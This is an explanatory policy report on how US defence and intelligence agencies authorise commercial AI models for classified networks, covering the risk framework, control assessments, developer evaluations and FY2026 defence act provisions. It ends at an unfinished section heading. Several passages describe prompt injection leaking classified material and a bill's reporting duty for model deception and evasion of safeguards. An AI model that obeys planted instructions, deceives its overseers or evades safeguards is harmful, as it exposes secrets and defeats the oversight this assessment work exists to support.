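# Accrediting commercial AI models for classified government networks, and the use of developers' evaluations

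## Authorisation to operate and how it applies to an AI model

An authorisation to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written decision to accept the risk of running an information system. US government agencies need one before they put a system into service, and many people still call the process accreditation. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the ATO as the federal government's formal mechanism for assessing and approving software, and reports complaints that the process is slow and duplicates work.

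Commercial AI models are a recent addition to the software that needs this approval. Large language models, such as those sold by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Defence and intelligence agencies want to use them on their classified networks, which carry secret information and are separate from the public internet. The companies test their models before release and publish some of the results. Whether a government official can rely on that testing depends first on what the official has to decide.

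### Who signs, and why

A classified network joins many systems together, and an intruder who gets into one can more easily reach the others. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for the American intelligence agencies. Its directive *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (ICD 503) states that when one agency accepts a risk, all of them have in effect accepted it. A named person therefore has to take responsibility for the risk.

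ODNI defines an authorisation as a decision to accept a defined level of risk from a system, at a particular level of security, in a specific environment. The person who signs it judges that the work justifies the known risks, but does not vouch that the system is free of faults. Because an authorisation covers a system installed in a particular place, it can apply to a specific installation of a company's model but not to the model in general.

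The authorising official, who signs the authorisation, must work for the government, so an AI company can supply evidence but cannot make the decision. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 8510.01 (DoD, 2022) likewise forbids delegating the role to anyone outside government. It also makes expertise in the technology a factor in choosing the official, which is a demanding condition when the technology is a language model. In an intelligence agency, the authorising official is normally the chief information officer. A deputy may sign only where a breach would do low or moderate harm, and the assessor who examines the system may not also approve it.

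### The seven steps

The procedure that leads to the signature comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) has seven steps, and each leaves documents behind it. Suppose that an army headquarters wants a chatbot to summarise Secret intelligence reports for its analysts. Under DoD's instruction its staff would go through the steps like this:

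1. Prepare. The headquarters assigns the roles, and the authorising official fixes the authorisation boundary, the line that says which components the decision will cover. The staff write a risk assessment and a set of security requirements, and enter the system in a register.
2. Categorise. The system owner, meaning the office answerable for the chatbot, describes the system and rates the harm that would follow if secrets leaked, if someone tampered with the data, or if the service went down. The result is a security categorisation, which the authorising official or a representative approves.
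3. Select. The owner chooses security controls (required safeguards such as access logging) from a government catalogue and adapts them to the system. This step yields the security plan and a strategy for monitoring the system later on.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place. Where they depart from the plan, the owner revises it, so that the document describes what they really built.
5. Assess. An assessor whom the authorising official has chosen checks that the controls are in place and work. The assessor first writes an assessment plan and then a security assessment report. For weaknesses that remain, the owner draws up a "plan of action and milestones", a list of repairs still to make.
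6. Authorise. The owner puts the authorisation package together, and the authorising official weighs the risk and signs a decision document.
7. Monitor. The owner and the assessor go on checking the system, update the package and report to the authorising official, who keeps the acceptance of risk under review. A disposal strategy covers the system's retirement.

The package contains the security plan, the security assessment report, all the plans of action, and the decision document. DoD treats these as the minimum another organisation needs before it can accept the system.

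### The possible decisions

DoD names four possible decisions and leaves their exact definitions to an official website, the RMF Knowledge Service. A full authorisation lets the headquarters run its chatbot for the purpose in the plan. An authorisation with conditions lets it run the chatbot within limits, or if it promises to fix a problem by a set date. An interim authorisation to test allows trials for a limited period but no ordinary use, and a denial keeps the system off the network. ODNI recognises three outcomes (authorised, authorised with conditions, not authorised) and requires the official to record the reasons and any restrictions.

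Conditions on an authorisation seem well suited to an AI model. An official who trusts the chatbot's security but doubts its summaries could limit its use to a small group of analysts, or require them to check each summary against the original report. Both sets of rules allow such conditions, but neither requires the official to consider them.

DoD has also added continuous authorisation, in which the official relies on ongoing monitoring data instead of a fresh review at fixed intervals. The approval stands for as long as the data show that the risk is still acceptable. This is attractive for software that changes every few weeks, but it makes the approval depend heavily on what the monitoring measures.

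### The rules for classified systems

NIST's guidelines do not bind national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve them. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, has adopted the guidelines with changes. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022) governs the categorise and select steps for all national security systems and overrides NIST's guidelines where the two differ.

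The main difference is that CNSS keeps a system's three security ratings separate, while the civilian rules apply the highest of them to the whole system. The ratings cover confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody improperly alters or destroys it) and availability (it is there when users need it), and CNSS sets each at low, moderate or high. The headquarters could rate its chatbot high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, because analysts can still read the reports themselves if the chatbot fails. It would then start from a set of controls matched to that combination.

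CNSS also makes more pessimistic assumptions than NIST. It assumes that national security organisations have insiders who mean harm, and that skilled foreign intruders may already be inside the systems. Its standard sets of controls do not specifically address classified information, so agencies add a supplementary set, called an overlay. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes a "Classified Systems Overlay" to CNSSI 1253 in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

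Three instruments apply the framework to classified networks: Instruction 8510.01 for defence systems, CNSSI 1253 for categorisation and controls on all national security systems, and ICD 503 for the intelligence agencies. The current versions date from July 2022 for the first two and October 2024 for ICD 503, which replaced a 2015 directive. A newer version of either 2022 document is unlikely but possible. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by a defence information centre, lists no successor to either up to August 2026, but it also missed the new ICD 503, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence. The Department of War, as DoD has styled itself since September 2025, still carries 8510.01 in its chief information officer's policy library, which is better evidence that the instruction is current.

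### What changed in September 2025

That month the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. In its press release, the department criticised the "previous" framework for static checklists and manual work, and promised automated checks with a "constant ATO posture". A reader could easily conclude that the seven steps no longer applied.

DoD's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, keeps the seven steps of the Risk Management Framework and groups them into five phases. The design phase covers prepare, categorise and select; build covers implement; test covers assess; onboard covers authorise; and operations covers monitor. Most of the new elements are in the later phases. Before a system joins the defence network, the team that will defend it reviews the risk and checks a set of critical controls and mandatory documents. The team can connect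 the system fully, or partly and in isolation. High-risk systems also get a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. Once the system is running, its data feed live dashboards, and a watch officer can disconnect it if the risk rises.

The reform is unfinished. The Department of War's *Pentagon's New Chief Information Officer Details Strategy* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told Congress in March 2026 that her office was moving from checklists to a risk-based approach. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that she told a Baltimore conference later that year that work on overhauling the framework and the ATO process had already begun. For now, a programme office still needs the same documents and signature as before, although more of the surrounding process is automated. The construct also applies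 only to DoD, and an intelligence agency still works under ICD 503.

### Impact Levels 6 and 7

Defence officials describe clouds by Impact Level. CNSS also uses "impact level" for its ratings of low, moderate and high, but the two scales are not interchangeable. The CNSS ratings measure the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The cloud scale takes account of that harm, but it also sets how sensitive the data in a cloud may be. It comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network. Of the four published levels, 2, 4 and 5 hold unclassified data of rising sensitivity and 6 holds data up to Secret, so the headquarters' chatbot belongs at Impact Level 6.

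The published scale has no level 7, but officials and vendors use "Impact Level 7" to mean environments for more highly classified data, chiefly Top Secret material and Sensitive Compartmented Information, the intelligence that only specially cleared people may read. The label is only semi-official, because no public guide defines what a cloud must do to earn it. This is probably because systems that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information fall under ODNI's directive. When a company advertises a model as available at Impact Level 7, a buyer learns roughly how secret the data may be, but has to ask who signed the authorisation and under which rules to find out which requirements the system met.

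### Three things that an official can authorise

When news reports say an AI model "has been approved for classified use", the approval can be for the cloud that hosts the model, the model service, or an application built on the model. The headquarters' chatbot depends on all three.

The cloud consists of guarded data centres, servers, network links and the software that keeps one customer's data away from another's. Assessors check its locks, staff clearances, encryption and patching. The Defense Information Systems Agency normally examines a cloud once for all defence users and grants a provisional authorisation, which other authorising officials build on. All of this can happen before anyone loads a language model, so a cloud's approval is not evidence about any model that later runs there.

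The model service is a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) together with the software that passes requests in and answers out. On an isolated network, this copy has to run inside the network because the chatbot cannot reach the developer's public servers. This raises new security questions about whether someone could have altered the weights on the way in, whether the service keeps the analysts' questions, whether the developer's staff can read them, and whether text from one user's session can appear in another's.

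This layer can be approved in more than one way. DoD does not require an ATO for technologies below the system level, which include software components and external services. These go through a narrower procedure called "Assess Only". A cloud provider may also bring the model service inside its own authorisation boundary, or a government office may run the model as a separate system with its own ATO. The same model could take different routes into different networks, so the claim that it "is authorised" means little unless the reader knows where the official drew the boundary.

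The application consists of the page where analysts type, the search tool that fetches reports from the archive, the standing instructions to the model, the user accounts and the logs. It belongs to the headquarters, whose own authorising official approves its use. The headquarters inherits the data centre's controls, meaning that it relies on safeguards the platform already provides and has had assessed, and does not re-examine them. Its assessor concentrates on what is new, above all on whether the search tool retrieves only reports that the analyst is allowed to see. If the tool passes any other report to the model, the summary will leak the contents, however secure the cloud is.

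DoD tells programmes to rate a system's risk by the most severe threat to any one of its components, so a flaw in the model service counts against the chatbot even if the headquarters' own part has no flaws. If an intelligence agency wanted the chatbot on a Top Secret network, the chatbot would need a separate evaluation there under ODNI's directive, because an authorising official has to approve a system on each security fabric (unclassified, Secret or Top Secret) on which it runs. The agency could reuse much of the earlier assessment, but it should test whatever the new environment had changed.

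### Securing a system and testing a model

A system can pass at every layer and still leave an analyst believing something false. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of a report in which a source could not confirm that a convoy had crossed a bridge, and the chatbot replies that the convoy crossed. The system has still met the measures of confidentiality, integrity and availability, because nobody without clearance has seen anything, the archived report is unchanged, and the service answered within seconds.

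This follows from the purpose of the framework. CNSS defines security controls as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. The assess step establishes whether those safeguards work, and an assessor can complete it honestly and thoroughly without reading any summaries.

In security practice, integrity concerns the improper alteration or destruction of data. The usual safeguards for it, such as change approvals and checks for tampering, would not detect a problem with this chatbot. Its false summary could be called a failure of integrity only in the ordinary sense that wrong information has reached the user.

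The authorising official has discretion to consider more than security. DoD asks the official to consider risk to operations and to individuals, and ODNI wants operational performance weighed alongside security. An official who had seen the convoy summary could therefore refuse to sign. But ODNI also requires the decision to rest on security and privacy assessments, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the likely damage from a breach, and that list does not include an error rate for summaries. If nobody else measures that rate, the official may sign without knowing to ask about it.

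DoD deliberately keeps user and functionality testing under a separate instruction, 5000.89, and states that the risk framework informs developmental and operational testing without replacing it. This division is sensible for conventional software such as a payroll system, where one team can check security while another checks that people are paid the right amount. It works less well for a language model, whose functionality is much harder to test. The model can answer the same question differently on different days, and nobody can write out in advance the correct summary of every report that analysts will give it.

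Security can also depend on how a model behaves. An adversary who knows that a chatbot will read a document can plant an instruction in it for the model to copy other material into its answer, a technique known as prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction and the answer reaches someone without permission to read that material, the model's behaviour has caused a breach of confidentiality. An inspection of access settings might well miss this risk, but a test of how often the model follows planted instructions would be directly relevant to it, and would be security evidence in the framework's terms.

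AI companies run many tests of both sorts. A developer evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities or behaviour that the model's maker runs or pays for. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. Neither is among the four documents in DoD's authorisation package, although the department expects the security assessment report to include results from "developer" test events. There, "developer" means whoever built the system under review, which for the headquarters' chatbot may be a contractor who has never seen how the model was trained.

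## What the rules require and what a developer may supply

An AI company's test results can support the government's assessment of a classified system, but under the current rules they can seldom replace it. Depending on the rule, an agency may use the developer's evidence as it stands or may need someone independent to check it first. Where a rule requires an independent assessor, the developer cannot assess its own product. Several recent laws leave open how developers' evidence may be used.

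An official is free to read a system card in any of these cases, but the important question is whether it can replace required testing.

### Testing by the developer

In NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), control SA-11 deals with developer testing. It obliges an agency to make five demands of whoever builds a system, a component or a service. The developer must:

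1. write and carry out a plan for assessing the security and privacy controls;
2. test as often, as deeply and as widely as the agency specifies;
3. produce evidence that it carried out the plan, together with the results;
4. run a process for fixing flaws that others can verify;
5. correct the flaws that the tests reveal.

An agency can meet SA-11 with the developer's evidence, without anyone else repeating the tests, because the control is meant to make developers test their own work.

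The headquarters' chatbot has two developers in this sense. The contractor who builds the application can run whatever tests the headquarters orders. The AI company sells much the same model to many customers and designed its tests without the headquarters in mind. The headquarters can get evidence from the company only through a contract, often the cloud provider's or the contractor's. A system card could supply part of the third item on the list, but it contributes less to the second because the company chose how deeply and widely to test.

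SA-11 concerns security and privacy controls, while much of a typical system card concerns what the model can do, such as writing code or answering biology questions. A high biology score is no evidence that access logging works. Results on prompt injection are much more relevant. An official therefore has to check each test in a system card, and will probably find that only a few of the results bear on any control.

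NIST's catalogue also contains enhancements, numbered in brackets, which strengthen a basic control. Under SA-11(3), an independent agent verifies that the developer carried out its assessment plan correctly, and verifies the resulting evidence. The agency sets the criteria for independence and must make sure that the agent has enough information to do the job, or the authority to obtain it.

If the AI company reports that its model obeyed 12 of 1,000 planted instructions, the agent need not rerun all 1,000 tests. To verify the figure, though, the agent would have to see the instructions, the model's answers and the scoring rule, and confirm that the company had tested the version it was now supplying. The agent could then find out whether the company had scored a partial leak as a success for the model. A company that treats its test prompts as trade secrets would have to show them to somebody,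 presumably under a confidentiality agreement.

NIST does not include SA-11(3) in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it applies only where CNSS, an agency or an overlay has added it. An official who plans to rely heavily on an AI company's tests has good reason to add it.

### Who may assess the controls

The framework's assess step relies on another control, CA-2, under which the developer's position is weaker. Enhancement CA-2(1), which NIST includes in the standard control sets for moderate and high systems, requires independent assessors. NIST defines independence as freedom from conflicts of interest and specifically rules out assessors who assess their own work, so an AI company cannot be the independent assessor of its own model.

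The assessor can still use the company's results. A sensible assessor would read them, repeat a sample of the tests, and spend most of the time on whatever the company had not tested. The security assessment report would then contain the assessor's own findings, some of them supported by the company's evidence.

An independent assessor can come from the private sector. The authorising official decides how independent the assessor must be, based on the system's sensitivity and the risk. When an AI company pays an outside group to test its model, the test is still a developer evaluation. Before treating the testers as independent, an official would want to know who chose the tests, whether the company could suppress a bad result, and whether the testers depend on the company for future work.

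Enhancement CA-2(3) looks more promising for developers. It allows an agency to use the results of control assessments by outside organisations, provided that the assessments meet requirements the agency sets. The agency chooses the organisation, and an AI company is an outside organisation. One could argue that an official may therefore name the company and accept its results.

That reading is hard to defend for a system that is also subject to CA-2(1), because CA-2(3) does not suspend the requirement for independence. NIST's examples of suitable outside organisations are accredited testing laboratories. In its discussion, NIST also directs agencies to consider their past experience with the organisation, its reputation, and how much detail it gives to support its results. The better reading is that agencies can use developer evidence under CA-2(3) only after someone independent has checked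 it. Because CA-2(3) covers assessments of controls, a score for general knowledge or reasoning would not qualify, whoever produced it.

### How laboratories evaluate commercial security products

The government already has a system for buying security products from companies that know far more about them than officials do. CNSS's *National Policy Governing the Acquisition of Information Assurance (IA) and IA-Enabled Information Technology Products* (CNSSP 11, 2013) requires commercial products that protect information on national security systems to go through an approved evaluation. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs, oversees these evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security.

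The maker of a firewall, for example, writes a "security target", which describes a particular version of the product and the security functions the maker claims for it. These claims must match a "protection profile", a list of requirements and test activities that the Partnership has approved for that type of product. The maker then hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the firewall and its documentation. The laboratory examines the documents, runs its own tests and writes a report. Government validators review the laboratory's work. If they are satisfied, the Partnership adds the firewall to a public list, and agencies can buy it without each repeating the evaluation.

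This is the clearest case of vendor evidence becoming acceptable after an independent check. The vendor supplies most of the information and pays for the work, but it does not write the requirements or judge the result. Evidently the vendor may pay as long as an accredited laboratory does the testing and the government reviews it.

Under a similar arrangement for language models, one evaluation could serve many agencies, and an AI company would have to share its confidential test data with only one laboratory. But CNSSP 11 probably does not cover a model that summarises reports, because the policy concerns products that provide security functions, such as the firewall and operating system around the model.

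The harder problem is writing a protection profile for AI models. A profile for firewalls can require the product to block traffic that a rule forbids, and two competent laboratories should agree on whether it did. The equivalent requirement for "summarises intelligence reports faithfully" is much less clear. A profile for some narrower behaviour, such as resistance to planted instructions, looks feasible, but attackers would keep inventing new instructions after the laboratory had finished testing.

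Even if a model were certified, the authorising official would still need an assessor to examine the system that uses it. Assessors already have to do this for certified firewalls, because a firewall with badly written rules lets intruders in. A badly designed application would create the same kind of problem for a certified model.

### Security guidance written for AI

In 2025 DoD published an *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* to help programmes apply the Risk Management Framework to AI systems. NIST is drafting comparable guidance as overlays to its catalogue. In an August 2025 concept paper, it proposed overlays for five situations, including an organisation using a generative AI assistant and a developer building AI models.

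Both projects start from the existing controls, so SA-11 and CA-2 keep their meaning. They add detail about how those controls apply to training data, model weights and the like. They do not make a company's evaluation equivalent to an independent assessment, and a document for tailoring controls would be an odd place to do so. The proposed overlay for developers could still be useful if government and industry agreed on which security tests a model developer should run, because an independent agent under SA-11(3) would then have a common standard for checking the evidence.

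### The defence act for 2026

Congress addressed AI testing in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Its provisions are newer than the control catalogue and explicitly cover AI models, but they mostly require officials to write further rules rather than settle what a developer can supply.

Section 1512 requires a department-wide security policy for AI systems, according to the text in ETO AGORA's archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address threats including planted instructions, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), tampering with models and data leaks. It must also include standards for testing and auditing. Because a security policy now covers these threats, a developer's tests for them become more relevant to an ATO, but the section does not specify who should do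 the testing.

Section 1513 deals with the companies' own security. It requires DoD to write a security framework for AI technology and then bind contractors to it through procurement rules (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The covered technology includes model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy. An intruder who could alter a company's evaluation software could make an unsafe model appear safe. Protecting that software therefore makes the developer's results somewhat more credible, though it does not make them independent.

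Section 1521 adds mandatory timelines for authorising officials considering an ATO for cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, also reports a requirement for an "expedited review process" for products seeking approval. Neither measure changes what counts as evidence, but an official facing a deadline will be tempted to use whatever evidence already exists, and for a commercial model most of that comes from the developer.

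### Section 1533 and whose assessments count

Section 1533 comes closest to addressing the question. It creates a team under DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, and requirements for documenting how a model was developed.

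Subparagraph (a)(5)(G) adds procedures for DoD to use other executive agencies' assessments to fulfil the framework's requirements. DoD could, for example, use a model assessment by a civilian agency such as NIST. The list contains no such procedure for developers' assessments.

The significance of the omission is debatable. Congress clearly considered the reuse of other people's assessments but provided only for those of government agencies, which suggests it did not expect a company's tests to satisfy the framework directly. But the list ends with any other elements that the team considers appropriate, and the documentation requirement will bring in material from developers anyway. The team could therefore write a procedure for accepting developer tests, with or without an independent check. The statute neither requires nor forbids this, so the choice would be the team's.

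The team's membership may influence the choice. Congress named information officers, AI officers, acquisition executives and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to the team. It did not name the department's operational testing office, although the Secretary may add it.

DoD's duty to apply the assessment framework also covers only "major" AI systems. A system is major if at least 500 of the department's people use it each year, it supports military operations or the department's business, and it is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. If only 200 analysts used the headquarters' chatbot, it would fall outside the definition even though it handled Secret intelligence.

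Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, object to this threshold because some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have few users. They also find terms such as "governance structures" too vague for Congress to judge progress by, and note that new frontier models come out many times a year while the framework is not due until June 2027. The number of users is a poor proxy for the harm a wrong answer could do, though some kind of threshold is defensible because DoD cannot assess every small tool in depth.

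### Sections 6602 and 6603 for the intelligence agencies

Two further sections apply to the intelligence agencies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (ETO AGORA, 2025) requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI it buys and the AI it builds. The evaluation must cover efficacy, safety, lawfulness and several other qualities. An agency head could use a developer's results in this work, but merely filing the system card would hardly amount to evaluating performance. The section is therefore best read as allowing developer evidence once the agency has examined it for itself.

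*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* (ETO AGORA) addresses commercial models on classified networks. It says the Director of National Intelligence must apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments.

The same section requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the Director designates, to set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The standards must include benchmarks for common uses. Congress names machine translation, object detection and object recognition, none of which resembles summarising a report, but the list is not exhaustive.

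The chief AI officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. This requirement implies that agencies will do some of their own testing, but it does not require them to test every model or forbid them to rely on the developer's results. The standards could require new tests on classified material, or they could allow an agency to check only the developer's results.

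### Deadlines in the act

The act gives these dates, with the periods of 180 days and one year counted from 18 December 2025:

| Date | What is due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | DoD establishes the AI assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | DoD develops and implements its AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | DoD updates Congress on the security framework for contractors | 1513 |
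| 31 August 2026 | DoD reports to Congress on its AI security practices | 1512 |
| 18 December 2026 | The intelligence community's chief information officer identifies AI systems that other agencies could reuse | 6602 |
| 1 January 2027 | DoD names lead organisations for AI in particular fields | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the assessment framework | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | DoD completes its assessments of major AI systems | 1533 |

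Section 6603 sets no deadline for its testing standards, and section 1513 sets none for the finished framework.

The June and August 2026 dates have passed without clear public evidence that DoD met any of them. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the June dates for the team and the status update but did not report that DoD had met either. The lack of public evidence is not strong evidence of failure, because the act sends the briefings and reports to congressional committees and does not require DoD to publish them.

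Other orders may overtake the framework before it is ready. Basumallik and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the Secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. That period ended in early October, eight months before the framework is due. Congress is also considering a successor act. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for onboarding, securing and authorising AI systems on the department's shared AI platforms. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the final act is still being negotiated.

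### Documents that a contract can demand

While the framework is unfinished, contracts are the most direct way to obtain evidence from a developer. In October 2026, DoD issued new guidance on buying language models, to implement a presidential order on "unbiased" AI. Contractors may have to supply documentation for the model or system, and acquisition officials may also ask about its training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

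The guidance addresses truthfulness and political neutrality, so an official could not use it to complete a security assessment, but it gives contracting staff ready-made wording for requesting a developer's evaluations. It is uncertain how far the guidance applies to classified networks. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that the White House memorandum behind the guidance does not apply to national security systems, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply its principles there where practicable.

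The same article, drawing on a DefenseScoop report, quotes DoD as acknowledging that the information available will vary with a contractor's place in the supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer. The headquarters' contractor, for example, may not have access to the AI company's unpublished test records.

### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

One bill would set firmer rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services the same day. As introduced, the bill is not binding.

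The bill concerns "high-consequence" applications, including AI in support of lethal targeting, some cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Before such an application could go into operational use, a senior official would have to determine in writing that it met a list of requirements. The official could rank no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The bill would cover the headquarters' chatbot if its summaries were used in decisions about whom or what to strike.

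The bill's first requirement is testing. The approving official would have to ensure that "the Department has completed" realistic developmental and operational testing, sufficient to judge the application's performance and reliability in the conditions in which people would use it. Where feasible, the tests would include an adversary trying to defeat the application. Since the bill puts this duty on the department, a developer's evaluation could not take the place of the testing. A developer might argue that the department "completes" a test when it hires a contractor to run one, or that the phrase "as appropriate to the application" allows a lighter approach. Under those readings, a company might be able to help with the work, but tests it ran for its own purposes before the contract existed would probably still not count as the department's.

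A contractor that supplies a designated frontier model would have a separate duty to report problems. It would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of model weights or the poisoning of training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evasion of safeguards, and a marked increase in the ability to attack computer systems. The contractor would not have to report such behaviour if it had already disclosed it to the department, which would give companies a reason to disclose bad evaluation results early. The reports would tell an authorising official what the company learned after it published its system card.

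### The power to waive requirements

While Congress has been adding requirements, DoD has given itself a way to waive others. The Department of War (2026), in a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, ordered its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The memorandum lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. It also tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release.

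The word "non-statutory" limits the board to requirements that do not come from an act of Congress. The Secretary also cannot give the board power over rules outside his own authority. The memorandum does not list the rules the board has power over, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Rule | Source of the requirement | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| DoD's ATO procedure (Instruction 8510.01) | The department's own policy | Yes, except where it repeats a statute or a CNSS rule |
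| DoD's test procedure (Instruction 5000.89) | The department's own policy | Yes, except where a statute requires the test or limits contractors' part in it |
| SA-11, CA-2 and their enhancements, on classified defence systems | NIST's catalogue, which CNSS and DoD have adopted | Yes for what DoD has added, doubtful for what CNSS requires |
| Evaluation of security products (CNSSP 11) | Interagency policy | Doubtful |
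| DoD's AI tailoring guide | The department's own guidance | Yes, so far as it requires anything |
| NIST's AI overlays | Drafts | There is nothing to waive yet |
| ICD 503 | The Director of National Intelligence | No |
| Sections 1512, 1513, 1521 and 1533 | Statute | No, but it could reach details that DoD adds in carrying them out |
| Sections 6602 and 6603 | Statute | No |
| S. 4656 | A bill | There is nothing to waive unless it becomes law, and then no |

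It is doubtful that the board can waive CNSS rules. CNSS acts under a presidential directive and sets policy for the whole government, so one department cannot simply cancel a CNSS decision. Federal information security law also requires agency heads to follow the security standards issued at the President's direction for national security systems, so waiving a CNSS rule might indirectly breach a statute. But CNSS lets agencies tailor controls to a particular system, and an official who wanted to drop SA-11(3) could probably do so that way, without asking the board for a waiver.

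The board could not excuse a major AI system from assessment, because Congress requires one in section 1533. But if the team's framework demanded 500 test questions where the statute required only "procedures for testing", the board could arguably reduce the number.

The case for a power of this kind is serious. In its report on the ATO process, CSET quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were awaiting approval. It adds that assessors rarely have expertise in the latest commercial software as well as knowledge of the mission and the framework, so even a slow review may not be a good one. Yet CSET rejects a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, to skip compliance before authorisation entirely. If an unassessed system exposed sensitive data, a financial penalty could not undo the damage.

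A waiver removes the duty to run a test, so the authorising official has less evidence on which to base a decision. The memorandum does not require the board to publish or explain its waivers, or to find other evidence in place of what it waives. The official would normally still have to sign, and for a newly released commercial model, the developer's own evaluations may be the only evidence available. They could then take the place of required testing without any rule that accepts them as a substitute.

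## Control assessments and inherited authorisations

The authorisation package for a commercial model will be long, even if an official has little besides the developer's own tests to show how the model behaves. Several hundred security controls apply to most military and intelligence systems, according to Carroll, and each one needs documents and an assessment. Most of this evidence concerns the cloud and the organisation around the model. Other people gathered much of it before the model arrived, when they authorised the platform it runs on.

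### How an assessor checks a control

Assessors work from NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A), a companion to the control catalogue. It provides a procedure for verifying each control, and agencies can adapt these procedures. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the guide, defines the three methods the procedures use. Examining means inspecting or analysing documents, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means questioning the people involved. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

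Suppose a control requires the headquarters to close the chatbot account of any analyst who leaves. The assessor reads the written procedure and the list of open accounts, asks the administrator how the help desk learns that someone has left, and then tries to log in to the accounts of former analysts. The old passwords may still work even if the written procedure is perfect and the administrator is sincere.

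The assessor also needs to know how thorough to be. The Art of Service's *Depth and Coverage Considerations in Tailoring*, a compliance firm's summary of the guide, lists three levels of rigour (basic, focused and comprehensive), with a sample size to suit the assurance needed. One assessor might try five old accounts and another every account from the past year. Both could report that the control works, so an official deciding how far to rely on that finding has to check the level of rigour and the sample.

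If three of twenty old accounts still work, the assessor records the failure in the security assessment report, and the owner then enters it in the plan of action and milestones. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021) describes such a plan as setting out tasks, the resources they need, milestones and completion dates. The headquarters might promise to disable the three accounts this week and to link the chatbot to the personnel database by 1 March. The authorising official can sign before the link is finished, but accepts the risk until then.

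The quality of this evidence depends heavily on the assessor. Carroll found that assessments range from a verbal authorisation over the telephone, through reviews of paperwork alone, to physical audits. Some assessors have demanded hardware documents for cloud systems that have no hardware of their own. Carroll expects AI to make the problem worse, because judging a model's training data takes very different skills from completing a compliance package.

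### What a system inherits

DoD sorts the controls that a system can inherit into three levels, according to DoD OIG. Department-wide policy satisfies 27 controls for every system, including the one that calls for an incident response policy. Each service or agency can add controls that its own policies satisfy. At the third level, systems hosted in a data centre inherit the protection of its door locks, guards, temperature controls and network defences.

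An application can inherit most of its controls. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) reports that applications on a software platform at US Transportation Command inherit about 80 per cent of their controls. Carroll gives a similar figure of more than 80 per cent for applications designed to run on such a platform.

Inheriting controls saves work, though perhaps not the most valuable work. Air Force auditors counted 21,936 inherited controls in the systems they reviewed and estimated that inheritance had saved more than 10,000 hours. That is roughly half an hour per control, which suggests that staff had mostly avoided paperwork and quick checks rather than long tests.

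### A model service in a Secret cloud region

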